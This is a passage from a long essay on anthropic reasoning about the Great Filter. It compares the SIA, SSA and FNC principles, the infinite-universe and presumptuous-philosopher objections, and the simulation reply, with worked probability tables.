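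|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | early | 2 | 1 | 2/30 | 1/20 |
| Y | early | 4 | 2 | 1/30 | 1/20 |
| A | late | 1 | 1 | 18/30 | 9/20 |
| B | late | 2 | 2 | 9/30 | 9/20 |

SIA doubles the weight of Y and B relative to X and A. But the total probability of an early filter is 1/10 both before and after the update, so the update gives no evidence about where the filter is.

Grace answered that the example lets the size of the world vary with the position of the filter. The worlds with an early filter are twice as large as their counterparts, which exactly makes up for the half of their planets that fail. She compared this to drawing from one of two urns, one containing balls with odd and even numbers and the other containing only odd numbers. Somebody picks an urn, draws an unknown number of balls from it, and tells you that number 17 came up. This should make you favour the odd urn, since the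 same number of draws would produce about twice as many odd balls from it. But if the person would draw two or four balls from the mixed urn and only one or two from the odd urn, number 17 is equally likely to come up either way, and you learn nothing about which urn was picked.

The urn example works only because somebody arranged to draw more balls from one urn, so it doesn't show that drawing number 17 is never evidence. Grace pointed out that if Armstrong added a one-planet world with an early filter and a four-planet world with a late filter, the usual shift toward a late filter would return. With the same mix of world sizes for early and late filters, a late-filter world has on average twice as many civilizations at our stage. The odds of a late filter then rise from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95 percent.

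Hanson objected instead that none of the four worlds had a filter beyond our stage, so the main effect could not appear. He read A and B as worlds in which the filter comes before life. Armstrong said he had left out worlds with a filter beyond our stage because they were not in our reference class. That seems to be a mistake, because a world whose filter lies in the future can have plenty of civilizations at our stage today, even though civilizations that exist in the future are not counted.

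Armstrong replied that fixing the size did not settle the matter, because the effect of SIA depends on the relative probabilities of X and Y and of A and B. He could choose these so that SIA favours an early filter. He was right about the arithmetic. If Y is nine times as likely as X, and A is nine times as likely as B, the probability of an early filter rises from a prior of 10 percent to about 16 percent.

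But under that prior, worlds with an early filter tend to be larger, and it is hard to see why they should be. The chance that a cell evolves on a planet does not determine how many planets there are. In a realistic case, where SIA would otherwise favour a late filter by a factor of a billion, worlds with an early filter would need a billion times as many planets to cancel the shift. A modest link between size and filter would weaken the shift, but only an almost perfect one would remove it. Armstrong himself believed that SIA made a late filter more likely overall, and insisted only that this was "very far from a proof".

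### An objection from knowing too much about Earth

The post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began from the thought that if we should take account of the date, perhaps we should also take account of everything else we know. You know a great deal about Earth, including its mass, its distance from the Sun, the composition of its air and soil, and which creatures evolved when. No other planet in the observable universe is likely to match all of that, so you could not be one of the aliens at our stage. Whether the filter is early or late, every hypothesis that fits your evidence contains exactly one planet on which you could be living, so SIA seems to give no reason to favor a late filter over an early one.

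The author later withdrew the objection. It compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth". Both hypotheses include your existence, so your existence cannot favour either. The comparison should be between an early and a late filter, based on how strongly each predicts that you would exist on Earth at all.

The post gives an example with four planets, including Earth. An early filter allows life on exactly one of them, and a late filter allows it on all four. Suppose for simplicity that you exist if Earth has life. The probability that you exist is 1/4 if the filter is early and 1 if it is late, so your existence multiplies the odds of a late filter by four.

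A comment that helped change the author's mind makes the same point with two places. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of life only on Earth, a 25 percent chance of life only at Alpha Centauri, and a 50 percent chance of life at both. When you learn that Earth has life, the chance that both have it rises from 50 to 67 percent, even if nobody at Alpha Centauri resembles you. The chance rises because Earth is usually empty in possible universes with little life, and you have ruled out the cases where Earth is empty.

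The objection therefore does not reduce the shift. But the reply assumes that you might not have existed, which opponents of SIA will not accept. It also assumes that the universe is small enough for an early filter to make your existence unlikely.

### Infinitely many observers in every world

The SIA argument may not work if the universe is infinite. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, noted that the most favoured cosmological theories imply an infinite world with infinitely many planets. If conditions in such a world vary randomly from place to place, even the rarest event happens infinitely often. There are then infinitely many civilizations at our stage, and even infinitely many exact copies of you, whether p is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10²⁰. SIA requires comparing the numbers in the two cases, but the ratio of infinity to infinity has no definite value.

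SIA stops giving answers in infinite worlds, and its supporters cannot avoid this problem by assuming that the universe is finite. Gunter (2019) explains in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* that SIA favours worlds with more observers, without limit. If you give any probability at all to an infinite number of observers, you should therefore end up certain of it.

A commenter under Armstrong's post noticed that this removes Grace's argument, because SIA no longer favors one civilization per star over one per galaxy. He thought that applying SSA within the infinite world would still bring back the classic doomsday shift. But SSA needs the fraction of observers who could be you, and Gunter shows that fractions have the same problem. If a lake contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, you cannot find your chance of catching a large one by dividing one number by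 the other.

The usual fix is to compare densities. We count the civilizations at our stage inside a very large sphere in each world, take the ratio, and let the spheres grow. If the ratio settles on one value wherever we centre the spheres, we use that value in place of the ratio of totals. With the same density of stars in both worlds, a world where p is 1 in 10 has a billion times as many civilizations at our stage in each large sphere as a world where p is 1 in 10¹⁰. The shift is therefore exactly as large as in a finite universe.

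Olson and Ord build this into their model by counting observers per unit of co-moving volume, a measure of space that stretches as the universe expands, so that it keeps roughly the same galaxies inside it. The repair rests on several assumptions:

- Matter and life are spread evenly enough on the largest scales for the ratio to settle down.
- The worlds are similar enough for a volume in one to correspond to a volume in the other. If one had ten times as many stars in each volume, counting per star and counting per volume would give different answers.
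- Space provides the right order in which to count. An infinite collection can give almost any ratio if you are free to count its members in a different order.

The third assumption causes the most trouble in cosmology. Some theories describe a vast universe whose many regions have different physical laws, and physicists disagree about how to assign probabilities when everything in it happens infinitely often. They call this the measure problem. Azhar and colleagues set the problem aside and expect their rule to apply to infinite universes once someone solves it.

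The filter is an easier case than most because early-filter and late-filter worlds can share the same physics and stars, and differ only in how often life gets through each step. Any method of counting regions that does not depend on biology should therefore give the same ratio.

Refusing to use densities at all would also cause a serious problem, because the empty sky would stop being evidence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* considers the suggestion that even if expanding civilizations fill 99.999 percent of an infinite universe, some empty pockets will always remain, and somebody may be living in one. If all that matters is that someone somewhere sees an empty sky, that observation fits a universe full of expanding civilizations as well as it fits a dead one. Hanson's inference to a Great Filter would then fail before SIA was applied. To keep the inference, we have to be able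 to say that such pockets are rare, which in an infinite universe is a claim about density.

Even so, you can use densities to judge what observers see without accepting that a higher density of observers makes a world more probable. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of SIA, compares theories by the density of observers they predict, which avoids an automatic preference for an infinite universe. It argues that within a fixed co-moving volume, your existence should, if anything, favour the theory with fewer observers. That rule would shift probability towards an early filter.

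## What other anthropic principles say

Grace's thesis examined whether rejecting SIA also removes the reason to expect a late filter. She applied SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) to the same model of the Great Filter, and asked how each principle should change someone's existing estimate of the risk of human extinction. FNC is Neal's rule of weighting each world by the chance that somebody in it has exactly your memories.

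SIA and FNC reliably raised the estimated risk. SSA raised it too, but gave different results with some parameters. The principles conflict, so at most one of them can be correct. Grace nevertheless concluded that we should raise our estimate of the risk before philosophers settle which principle is right, as long as we are confident that one of the three is.

### The thousand planets under SSA

Grace's three-planet diagram also yields a result for SSA. If the reference class includes everyone in the diagram, the SSA weights are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, the shares of the population at our stage. They raise the chance of a late filter from 33 percent to about 45 percent, compared with 60 percent under SIA.

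The two worlds with 1,000 planets show more clearly how much depends on the reference class. One planet reaches our stage in the early-filter world, and all 1,000 do in the late-filter world. One civilization expands in each world. Suppose that animals, which might count as observers, live on a planet before a civilization arises there. Suppose also that every stage has the same number of observers per planet, except that an expanding civilization has a million times as many.

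| Rule | Reference class | Early-filter weight | Late-filter weight | Odds for the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | any | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| SSA | our stage only | 1/1 | 1,000/1,000 | even |
| SSA | our stage and earlier animals, with the early filter after the animals | 1/1,001 | 1,000/2,000 | about 500 to 1 |
| SSA | our stage and earlier animals, with the early filter before the animals | 1/2 | 1,000/2,000 | even |
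| SSA | our stage and the expanding civilization | 1/1,000,001 | 1,000/1,001,000 | about 1,000 to 1 |

If the reference class contains only observers at our stage, you could be any of them, so SSA gives no reason to prefer either world. The only evidence left is the empty sky, which in the earlier example favoured a low chance of expansion by just 83 to 80.

Adding animals makes a difference only if the early filter comes after animals evolve. In that case, all 1,000 planets in the early-filter world have animals but only one has a civilization, so just one observer in 1,001 is at our stage. In the late-filter world, half of observers are at our stage. If the early filter comes before animals evolve, the planets it stops have neither animals nor civilizations, so half of observers are at our stage in both worlds.

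The last row is a version of the classic doomsday argument. Both worlds have the same huge future population, but the late-filter world has a thousand times as many people at our stage, so a larger share of its people are at our stage. The strength of this shift depends on the size of the future population. If the expanding civilization had no more members than a civilization at our stage, the odds would be only 2 to 1.

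SSA can also favour an early filter. Suppose that in the late-filter world, the civilizations that fail to expand survive at home, and each eventually has nine times as many people after our stage as during it. Suppose also that your reference class includes these later people but excludes the members of expanding civilizations, because they are too different from you. Then only about a tenth of the class is at our stage in the late-filter world, compared with all of it in the early-filter world, so SSA favours the early filter by about 10 to 1.

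If those civilizations had died out instead, SSA with the same class would give even odds. It therefore favors extinction over quiet survival by 10 to 1, whereas SIA favors neither because both leave the same number of people at our stage. The thesis is about extinction, but SIA only raises the chance of a late filter and does not determine how much of that filter is fatal.

Neal objected to SSA because its answers depend on the choice of reference class. He thought that this choice, unlike a prior probability, has no connection to factual beliefs and reflects, if anything, an ethical judgement.

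### Conditioning on everything you remember

Under FNC you need no reference class, and you do not use the further fact that the person with your memories is you.

Neal uses an experiment to explain why all the memories matter. It has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely, and you are one of them. Everyone flips a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that *somebody* got this sequence, you would think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one, because a single subject has a 1 in 8 chance of getting it and the chance that at least one of 20 does is 93 percent.

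But you also know that one of the subjects has your hair colour, your taste in music and your taste in food. The chance that any given subject matches all of this is tiny, so a match is almost exactly 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. Reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you gives the same answer.

The same mathematics applies to civilizations. Let e be the chance that one civilization contains somebody with your exact memories, and n the number of civilizations at our stage. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them contains such a person is

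1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

When e × n is small, this is very close to e × n, so doubling the number of civilizations doubles the weight of the world, as it does under SIA. Once a match is nearly certain, further civilizations add almost nothing to the weight. The next table compares the early-filter world (n = 1) with the late-filter world (n = 1,000).

| e | Chance of a match with an early filter | Chance of a match with a late filter | Odds for the late filter |
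|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | about 630 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | over 99.9% | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | almost 100% | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | even |

The top row is by far the most realistic. Neal estimated that even if each neuron in a brain stored only one bit of information, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. He put the number of observers in the observable universe at 10⁴² on generous assumptions. FNC therefore agrees with SIA unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. In an infinite universe, somebody has your memories whether the filter is early or late, so the shift towards a late filter disappears. Neal advised ignoring infinity for the time being, as everyone does in everyday life, and suspected that it would not matter for questions about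 our own region of space.

FNC also shows why SIA has to count only the observers who could be you. If SIA counted all observers, it would seem to strongly support the theory that bacteria are intelligent, since Earth has about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans. Under FNC the theory gains no support, because intelligent bacteria would not make a human with your memories any more likely to exist. SSA with a reference class of all intelligent beings makes the theory 10²¹ times less likely, because if it were true you would probably have been a bacterium.

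### An earlier and milder pessimism

Neal applied FNC to the Fermi paradox in 2006, four years before Grace's post, and found what he called a "doomsday" aspect. He pointed out that somebody who remembers our night sky can only have arisen at our own star. FNC nevertheless favours a universe with many civilizations, because the unknown factors that made your existence likely here would also make civilizations likely elsewhere. But if they are too common, one of them would probably have reached Earth or made itself known before you were born. The chance that you exist is

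p × exp(−f·p·V).

Here p is the chance that somebody with your memories arises if no other species interferes, f measures how likely other species are to interfere, and V measures how many opportunities they have had. The formula has the same form as the one for SIA and the empty sky, with f replacing q.

Neal took one of the factors that make up f, which could be the chance that a technological civilization avoids destroying itself. He gave it an average of 11.1 percent before applying FNC. FNC lowered the average to 9.7, 9.3 and 8.9 percent for V = 0.1, 1 and 10 respectively, a much smaller fall than in most of Grace's examples.

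The difference comes from the prior. Neal's prior put a 95 percent chance on the factor lying between about 4 and 25 percent, so it gave almost no probability to the tiny values that would explain the silence by themselves. Dividing that prior by the factor, as in Olson and Ord's rule, lowers the average to about 9 percent, which is close to what he found. Someone who already thinks that extreme late filters are practically impossible can therefore accept FNC or SIA and become only slightly more pessimistic.

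### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom and Ćirković. Physicists have two theories that seem equally likely. The first says the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second says it contains a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment will refute one of the theories. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first.

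Neal adds that the philosopher would keep this view after almost any experiment, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud is far greater than one in a trillion.

The late filter raises the same problem for biology. If the total filter is twenty powers of ten, SIA favours an even split between past and future steps over a late filter of only one power of ten by a billion to one. Suppose you began with even odds before applying SIA, and biologists then found evidence that was a thousand times as likely if the past steps were very hard. You would still favour the larger late filter by a million to one. It is hard to believe that merely existing should make anyone so resistant to biological evidence.

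Neal separates two versions of the objection, one in which the theories differ in the size of the universe and one in which they agree on its size but differ in how densely observers occupy it. He sees no clear answer in the first version, partly because we have no good basis for assigning prior probabilities to universes of different sizes. He thinks it is reasonable to favour more observers in the second. The filter argument belongs to the second version, since the early-filter and late-filter worlds can contain the same stars.

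Neal supports this with a thought experiment in which a few beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not it has planets. He applies it to a theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow part of the galaxy. If nobody yet knew where in the galaxy the Sun was, the beings in its atmosphere would count our existence as evidence against the theory, because the theory implies that most stars have no such planet. We have the same information as they do, so we should reach the same conclusion after talking it over with them.

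We can put companions like these beside each of the 1,000 planets. A companion who finds a civilization on its planet has seen something that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the early-filter world and was certain in the late-filter world. It should therefore favour the late filter by 1,000 to 1. SIA gives the same answer, but the companion needs no anthropic principle to reach it.

A supporter of SSA can avoid the disagreement by putting humans and companions in the same reference class. If there are very few companions, they make up a larger share of all observers in the early-filter world, so a companion should begin by favouring that world by almost 1,000 to 1. Finding a civilization then brings the odds back to about even, in agreement with the humans. If companions vastly outnumber members of civilizations, the initial preference disappears, and humans and companions both end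 up favouring the late filter by about 1,000 to 1. So SSA can be made consistent, but what it implies about the filter then depends on how many beings live inside stars, which is not evidence about how hard it is for a planet to produce a civilization.

The companion argument is not conclusive. A companion could have found the planet empty but members of its civilization could not, and someone might hold that this difference matters even between people who know the same facts. Anyone who holds this view must accept that two reasonable people can share all their information, discuss it fully and still give odds that differ a thousandfold.

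### What it costs to reject SIA

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) defends SIA but admits that the presumptuous philosopher is a bad result. He opens with a more extreme version of God's coin toss, one of the worst cases for SIA. If heads creates one person and tails creates a million, the chance of heads under SIA is about one in a million.

His main argument is that SSA has worse problems. It can lead to conclusions about scientific theories that are just as presumptuous as SIA's. It can also imply that you should be extremely confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. In one of his examples, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you resolve to create a great many observers if it doesn't swerve. Under SSA, you should then expect the boulder to swerve.

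*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*) gives a simpler case of the same kind. A device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. Otherwise, humanity will probably have a very long future. Suppose that future would make the total number of people a thousand times larger. The doomsday argument then multiplies the odds of 47 by a thousand, raising its probability from 2 percent to about 95 percent. The paper argues that any view that rejects SIA leads to results like this one. In reply to the suggestion that future people fall outside your reference class, it calls that restriction parochial and asks what is so special about current people.

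SIA leaves the chance of 47 at 2 percent, for the same reason that it cancels the classic doomsday argument. The chance would stay at 2 percent even if we knew that every civilization at our stage faced such a device, because Grace's argument changes our estimate of q only when q is unknown.

SIA also gives the answer that many philosophers want in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If they repeated this many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads, so under SIA she should put the chance of heads at one third each time she wakes. SSA, as its supporters usually apply it here, gives one half. Carlsmith thinks any better theory should probably keep the answer of one third. But he finds SIA's good results closely tied to some of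 its bad ones, so it is doubtful that anyone will find a rule with only the good ones.

His conclusion is cautious. He calls the presumptuous philosopher a bullet "we should consider biting" unless someone finds a theory better than both SIA and SSA. He also acknowledges that SIA has trouble with infinite universes and produces a doomsday argument through the Great Filter. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* is less cautious, treating SIA as obvious and the rival views as untenable.

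### Lacki's alternative to both rules

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) rejects both SSA and SIA. It begins with a parable about a teacher who reasons that we cannot be at the exact centre of history. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95 percent confident that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. It might be zero or many trillions. A popular form of the doomsday argument excludes the beginning and end of history instead of the middle. The teacher's reasoning is as valid as that argument, but both are useless for predicting the future.

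The Bayesian version of the doomsday argument is harder to dismiss. Lacki traces its force to the way SSA lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of observers it adds to your reference class. If the class includes all observers, SSA penalizes hypotheses that include aliens, people in distant parts of the universe and finally anyone except you. Unrestricted SSA therefore leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being.

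The penalty can also be too large for any evidence to overcome. Lacki notes that it can exceed a factor of 10⁴⁰ for a civilization that spreads between galaxies. If astronomers announced the discovery of a society spanning a galaxy, a consistent user of the argument would have to conclude that the astronomers were faking the data.

SIA removes this penalty, but Lacki considers its starting point equally absurd. Nobody starts out thinking that humanity is 10²⁰ times as likely to fill the galaxy as to go extinct in 2100, and then returns to even odds after learning the date.

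Lacki's replacement, Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, starts with detailed physical hypotheses that specify which observations occur where. Facts about which observer you are, or what time it is, are never direct evidence for or against a physical theory. They only determine how much weight you give to provisional assessments made from different possible locations. In this framework, the doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves, although it can work for an outside observer.

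This rules out the doomsday shift in the last row of the SSA table. It is less clear whether it also rules out the shift under FNC, because the existence of a person with your memories is a physical fact as well as a fact about who you are, and detailed hypotheses can give it different probabilities. A defender of Lacki's approach would have to explain why that fact is not evidence about how hard the past steps were.

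### Raising the estimate without choosing a principle

Grace's claim that we can leave the dispute unresolved is not true for every version of SSA. Someone who is sure of SSA and whose reference class contains only our stage has no reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a late filter. The next table gives that chance under four of the rules, for priors of 1 percent and 50 percent.

| Rule | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
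|---|---|---|
| SIA, or FNC with a tiny e | 91% | 99.9% |
| SSA with animals, and the early filter after them | 83% | 99.8% |
| SSA with our stage only | 1% | 50% |
| SSA with populous quiet civilizations but no expanding one | 0.1% | 9% |

Her claim is more persuasive for someone who is unsure which rule is right. Suppose you average the rules' answers, weighting each by your confidence in that rule. If you start at 1 percent, the rule in the last row can lower your estimate by less than one percentage point, but SIA can raise it by 90. Even if you split all your confidence between those two rules, about 1 percent confidence in SIA would be enough to raise your estimate overall. If you start at 50 percent, the possible changes are closer in size, and you would need about 45 percent confidence in SIA.

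A serious drawback of averaging is that the most extreme rule determines the result. With a total filter of twenty-two powers of ten, SIA raises Grace's prior of one in a billion to about 91 percent. Somebody with 10 percent confidence in SIA, and the rest in a rule that gives no shift, would end up at about 9 percent, which is 90 million times their prior. Critics who reject SIA as presumptuous will not want to accept nearly the same presumption in this form. They could instead reason by whichever principle they find most plausible, but they would then need to resolve the dispute that Grace hoped to set aside.

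Her condition that one of the three principles is correct is also open to doubt, because there are alternatives. These include Lacki's framework, the rule that Brewer and colleagues proposed in 2026, which removes the shift, and the rule in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, which reverses it. The choice of principle also affects more detailed models. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares SIA, SSA and an approach based on decision theory in one model of expanding civilizations.

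## Simulated observers

Even if SIA is correct, it may not lead to Grace's conclusion. Her argument, like Olson and Ord's model, assumes that observers at our stage live only on planets where they evolved. Xu objects that an expanding civilization could run computer simulations of people who seem to live at our stage and see an empty sky. If there were enough of these people, SIA would favour worlds where civilizations succeed in expanding.

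### Bostrom's three alternatives

The objection builds on the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of their own history or variations on it.
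3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

If the first two are false, simulated people vastly outnumber the original ones. Bostrom holds that if we know what fraction of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and can't tell from our own experience whether we are, our credence that we are simulated should equal that fraction.

He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. Nearly all of these would go to simulating brains, because distant stars and the inside of the Earth would need to look right only when someone observed them. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so even at the higher estimate it could simulate a million complete histories every second.

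Bostrom does not rely on SIA, and his argument does not establish which of the three statements is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* puts the figure he defended earlier at around 20 percent. The first statement describes a fatal late filter, so such a filter remains possible. SIA shifts probability toward the third statement, because the first two imply far fewer observers like us.

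### Adding simulations to the count

Let S be the number of simulated observers who could be you, per expanding civilization, divided by the number of observers on one planet at our stage. Simulated people who know that they are simulated do not count towards S. Leaving out the prior and the evidence from the sky, the weight of a world is proportional to

p + p·q·S.

The first term counts evolved observers and the second counts simulated ones. Simulated observers are in the majority when S exceeds 1/q. If 1 civilization in 1,000 expands, each expanding civilization must simulate more than 1,000 planets' worth of people for simulated observers to outnumber evolved ones.

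On Bostrom's figures, a civilization could easily run enough simulated histories. Suppose the filter is twenty powers of ten and all of it is late, so that q is 10⁻²⁰. A civilization with one planet-sized computer at each of 10²⁰ stars could run 10²⁶ histories in a second, a million times as many as it would need.

We can see what happens to the doomsday shift by taking the worlds with 1,000 planets, setting S to a trillion, and adding a third world in which nobody expands.

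| World | Civilizations at our stage | Expanding civilizations | Weight without simulations | Weight with simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000,000,001 |
| Late filter | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,001,000 |
| Nobody expands | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Counting simulated observers removes the thousandfold preference for the late filter over the early one. Both worlds contain one expanding civilization, whose simulations far outnumber the observers who evolved, so the two weights differ by only about one part in a billion. The world where no civilization expands has a billionth of the weight of either.

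Xu gives a similar illustration for whole galaxies, using a hypothetical ratio. Suppose an intergalactic civilization would simulate, per galaxy, a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position as would evolve in a galaxy full of civilizations that never expand. Other things being equal, SIA then favours expansion with simulations over the doomsday scenario by a trillion to one.

The number of simulated people cannot keep growing in proportion to p·q, because expanding civilizations eventually have to share the same stars. Once there is about one expanding civilization for each region that a civilization can reach, additional civilizations would add little computing power. For a region of 10²⁰ stars, this requires p·q to be around 10⁻²⁰ or higher. A world with p at 10⁻²⁰ and q near 1 would have about as many simulated people as a world with p near 1 and q at 10⁻²⁰, so SIA gives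 little reason to favor either, and their relative probability depends on your prior.

Simulated people also could not learn the size of the real filter by looking at the sky. *Fermi's Paradox* notes that the simulation might leave out other civilizations, just as astronomers' models of the Sun's interior leave out other stars. Xu concludes that SIA implies we are in a simulation run by an intergalactic civilization and leaves us "without strong views on late filters for unsimulated reality".

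However, a civilization can run simulations without leaving its star. If nearly every star had a quiet civilization with one planet-sized computer, together they could simulate as many people as a single expanding civilization with the same number of computers. SIA therefore counts heavily against extinction, but not necessarily against civilizations staying at their own stars. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers civilizations that lie dormant now to compute far more in the distant future. It suggests that SIA supports this hypothesis, and that both SIA and SSA may support the view that we are in a historical simulation run in that later era.

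FNC gives a slightly different count. Exact reruns of one history would add nothing, because one person with your memories is enough, but simulations of many different histories would count like additional planets. Xu observes that this kind of reasoning undermines itself, since it requires a world without duplicate observers but predicts a great many of them.

### The version from 2012

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already followed SIA through the same two stages in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They examined whether human evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce. Intelligence might be so hard to produce that it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, and we could not tell because of the observation selection effect.

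SIA rules out the possibility that intelligence is hard to evolve, almost regardless of the other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even if everything else favoured this possibility by a trillion trillion to one, a supporter of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

They then added the observation that we see no sign of other civilizations, which at first gives Grace's result. Even someone who starts with only 0.1 percent credence in a late filter should end up favouring one, whether the obstacle is that space travel is impossible or that advanced civilizations forbid newcomers from doing anything conspicuous.

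The SIA doomsday argument assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that SIA tends to undermine this assumption, because it can raise a small initial credence in the simulation hypothesis to extreme confidence. In that case, intelligence has to evolve often enough for advanced civilizations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, but it could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

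### How much doubt about simulations is enough?

The obvious reply is that nobody will run such simulations, or that they will contain no conscious people. Bostrom assumed that a computer reproducing the structure of a brain in enough detail would have experiences, and acknowledged that this is somewhat controversial. Others doubt that such simulations could be built. Vazza argued in 2025 that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators don't need to simulate a whole universe, only to make it look real to the people inside.

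In *are we so good to simulate*, Grace accepts that simulating history might take extremely few resources, but points out that a civilization with finite resources can do only a few of the astronomically many things that take so little. Running a mind takes about the same resources whether or not it is deceived about where it is, and she sees no reason to devote far more resources to deceived minds than to minds in touch with the real world. She guesses that among minds who think they are in a given place, those who are right outnumber the others by at least a thousand to one.

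A reader replied that the total future population could outweigh this. For example, 10¹² people might live before simulations become easy to run, and later civilizations might create 10¹⁸ virtual minds. If only 1 in 10,000 of those minds were deceived into thinking they lived in the early period, 99 percent of all those who thought so would be wrong.

Under SIA, even strong doubts about whether expanding civilizations run simulations make little difference. The next table starts with even odds between the early-filter and late-filter worlds. It varies the credence that expanding civilizations run simulations with S at a trillion rather than running none.

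| Initial credence in such simulations | Chance that you are simulated | Odds for the late filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9999% | even |
| 1 in a million | 99.95% | almost even |
| 1 in a billion | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.2% | 500 to 1 |
| zero | 0% | 1,000 to 1 |

To keep most of the doomsday shift, you would have to be almost as sure that nobody runs these simulations as you are that a given player won't win the lottery twice in a row. A larger S requires even more certainty. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a small probability of technology that allows arbitrarily vast computation can dominate the calculation.

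SSA does not amplify small credences in this way. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of no simulations and a 10 percent chance of 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If both kinds of people are in the reference class, the chance that you are simulated is just under 10 percent under SSA and about 91 percent under SIA.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, reaches odds of 10 to 1 from the same numbers without assuming SIA. He assumes a 10 percent chance of many simulations *given that you are unsimulated*, so the expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person is ten. But a supporter of SSA who starts with a 10 percent chance of many simulations would not keep it at 10 percent after learning that they are unsimulated. Under SSA, that is strong evidence against many simulations and lowers their probability to about 0.1 percent.

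Thomas also considers an objection that could reduce S to zero. If you know that your universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, you cannot be in a small simulation that merely looks that way, so SIA should not count people in such simulations. Grace's argument would then hold in full. Thomas tentatively replies that when appearances strongly suggest you are simulated, you may not be able to know that the universe is as it appears. You could also treat only how things appear as your evidence, and they would appear the same to a simulated person.

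### If you are not simulated

Xu's argument does not undermine Grace's if you assume that you are not simulated. The term p·q·S then drops out, and SIA favours the late filter as strongly as before. Someone can therefore believe that they are almost certainly simulated and have no firm view about the filter in the real universe, but still hold that if they are unsimulated, their civilization probably faces a large late filter.

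This conditional conclusion could matter a great deal in practice, because unsimulated people at our stage might influence what happens across many galaxies, including whether anyone ever runs simulations there, whereas people in a simulation might influence only a program that is about to end. If you care about the larger effects, you may have reason to plan as though you were unsimulated, even if you think that's unlikely. The strength of that reason depends on whether the difference in stakes is as large as the odds against your being unsimulated.

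Xu does not endorse using SIA for decisions, and prefers an approach closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is about how to act rather than which probabilities to assign.

### If you are

A simulated civilization may still have little chance of expanding, because simulating early history takes much less computation than simulating a future among the stars. Suppose an expanding civilization has a million times as many members as a civilization at our stage, and the computation a simulation needs is proportional to the number of people in it. If simulators split their computing power equally between histories that stop at our stage and histories that continue through the expansion, only about one simulated civilization in a million would expand.

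Bostrom suggests that the simulators might also stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it began to do so. Most civilizations would then be simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own. He adds that ending a civilization need not mean ending the individuals in it.

Thomas quotes a more drastic suggestion by Jenkins that simulations probably end at the point in history when the technology to create them becomes widely available. If so, planning beyond that date would be futile. Thomas calls the suggestion highly speculative but possibly worth taking seriously.

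On this view SIA still predicts that our civilization will not expand, but the obstacle would be the simulators' limited resources or their rules. That obstacle would be no evidence about whether civilizations in the real universe destroy themselves, and measures such as refuges would not remove it.

The simulation reply refutes the step from SIA to an unconditional belief in a late filter in the real universe, unless you are almost certain that nobody simulates people like us. Grace's argument works only if a weaker early filter means more observers in our position, and this fails if most of those observers are simulated. The reply does not refute Grace's inference about civilizations that know they are unsimulated.

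Few people will want to accept that they are almost certainly simulated just because they gave the idea a one-in-a-million chance. They can reasonably treat this implication as evidence against SIA, but then they also lose the main reason for accepting Grace's conclusion. It would be inconsistent to let SIA multiply a small credence in a late filter but not a small credence in simulations. Shulman and Bostrom leave supporters of SIA free to accept such results, but advise anyone who thinks observations should carry more weight to look for an alternative. They turn to the record of evolution on Earth.

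## Evidence from the timing of evolution on Earth

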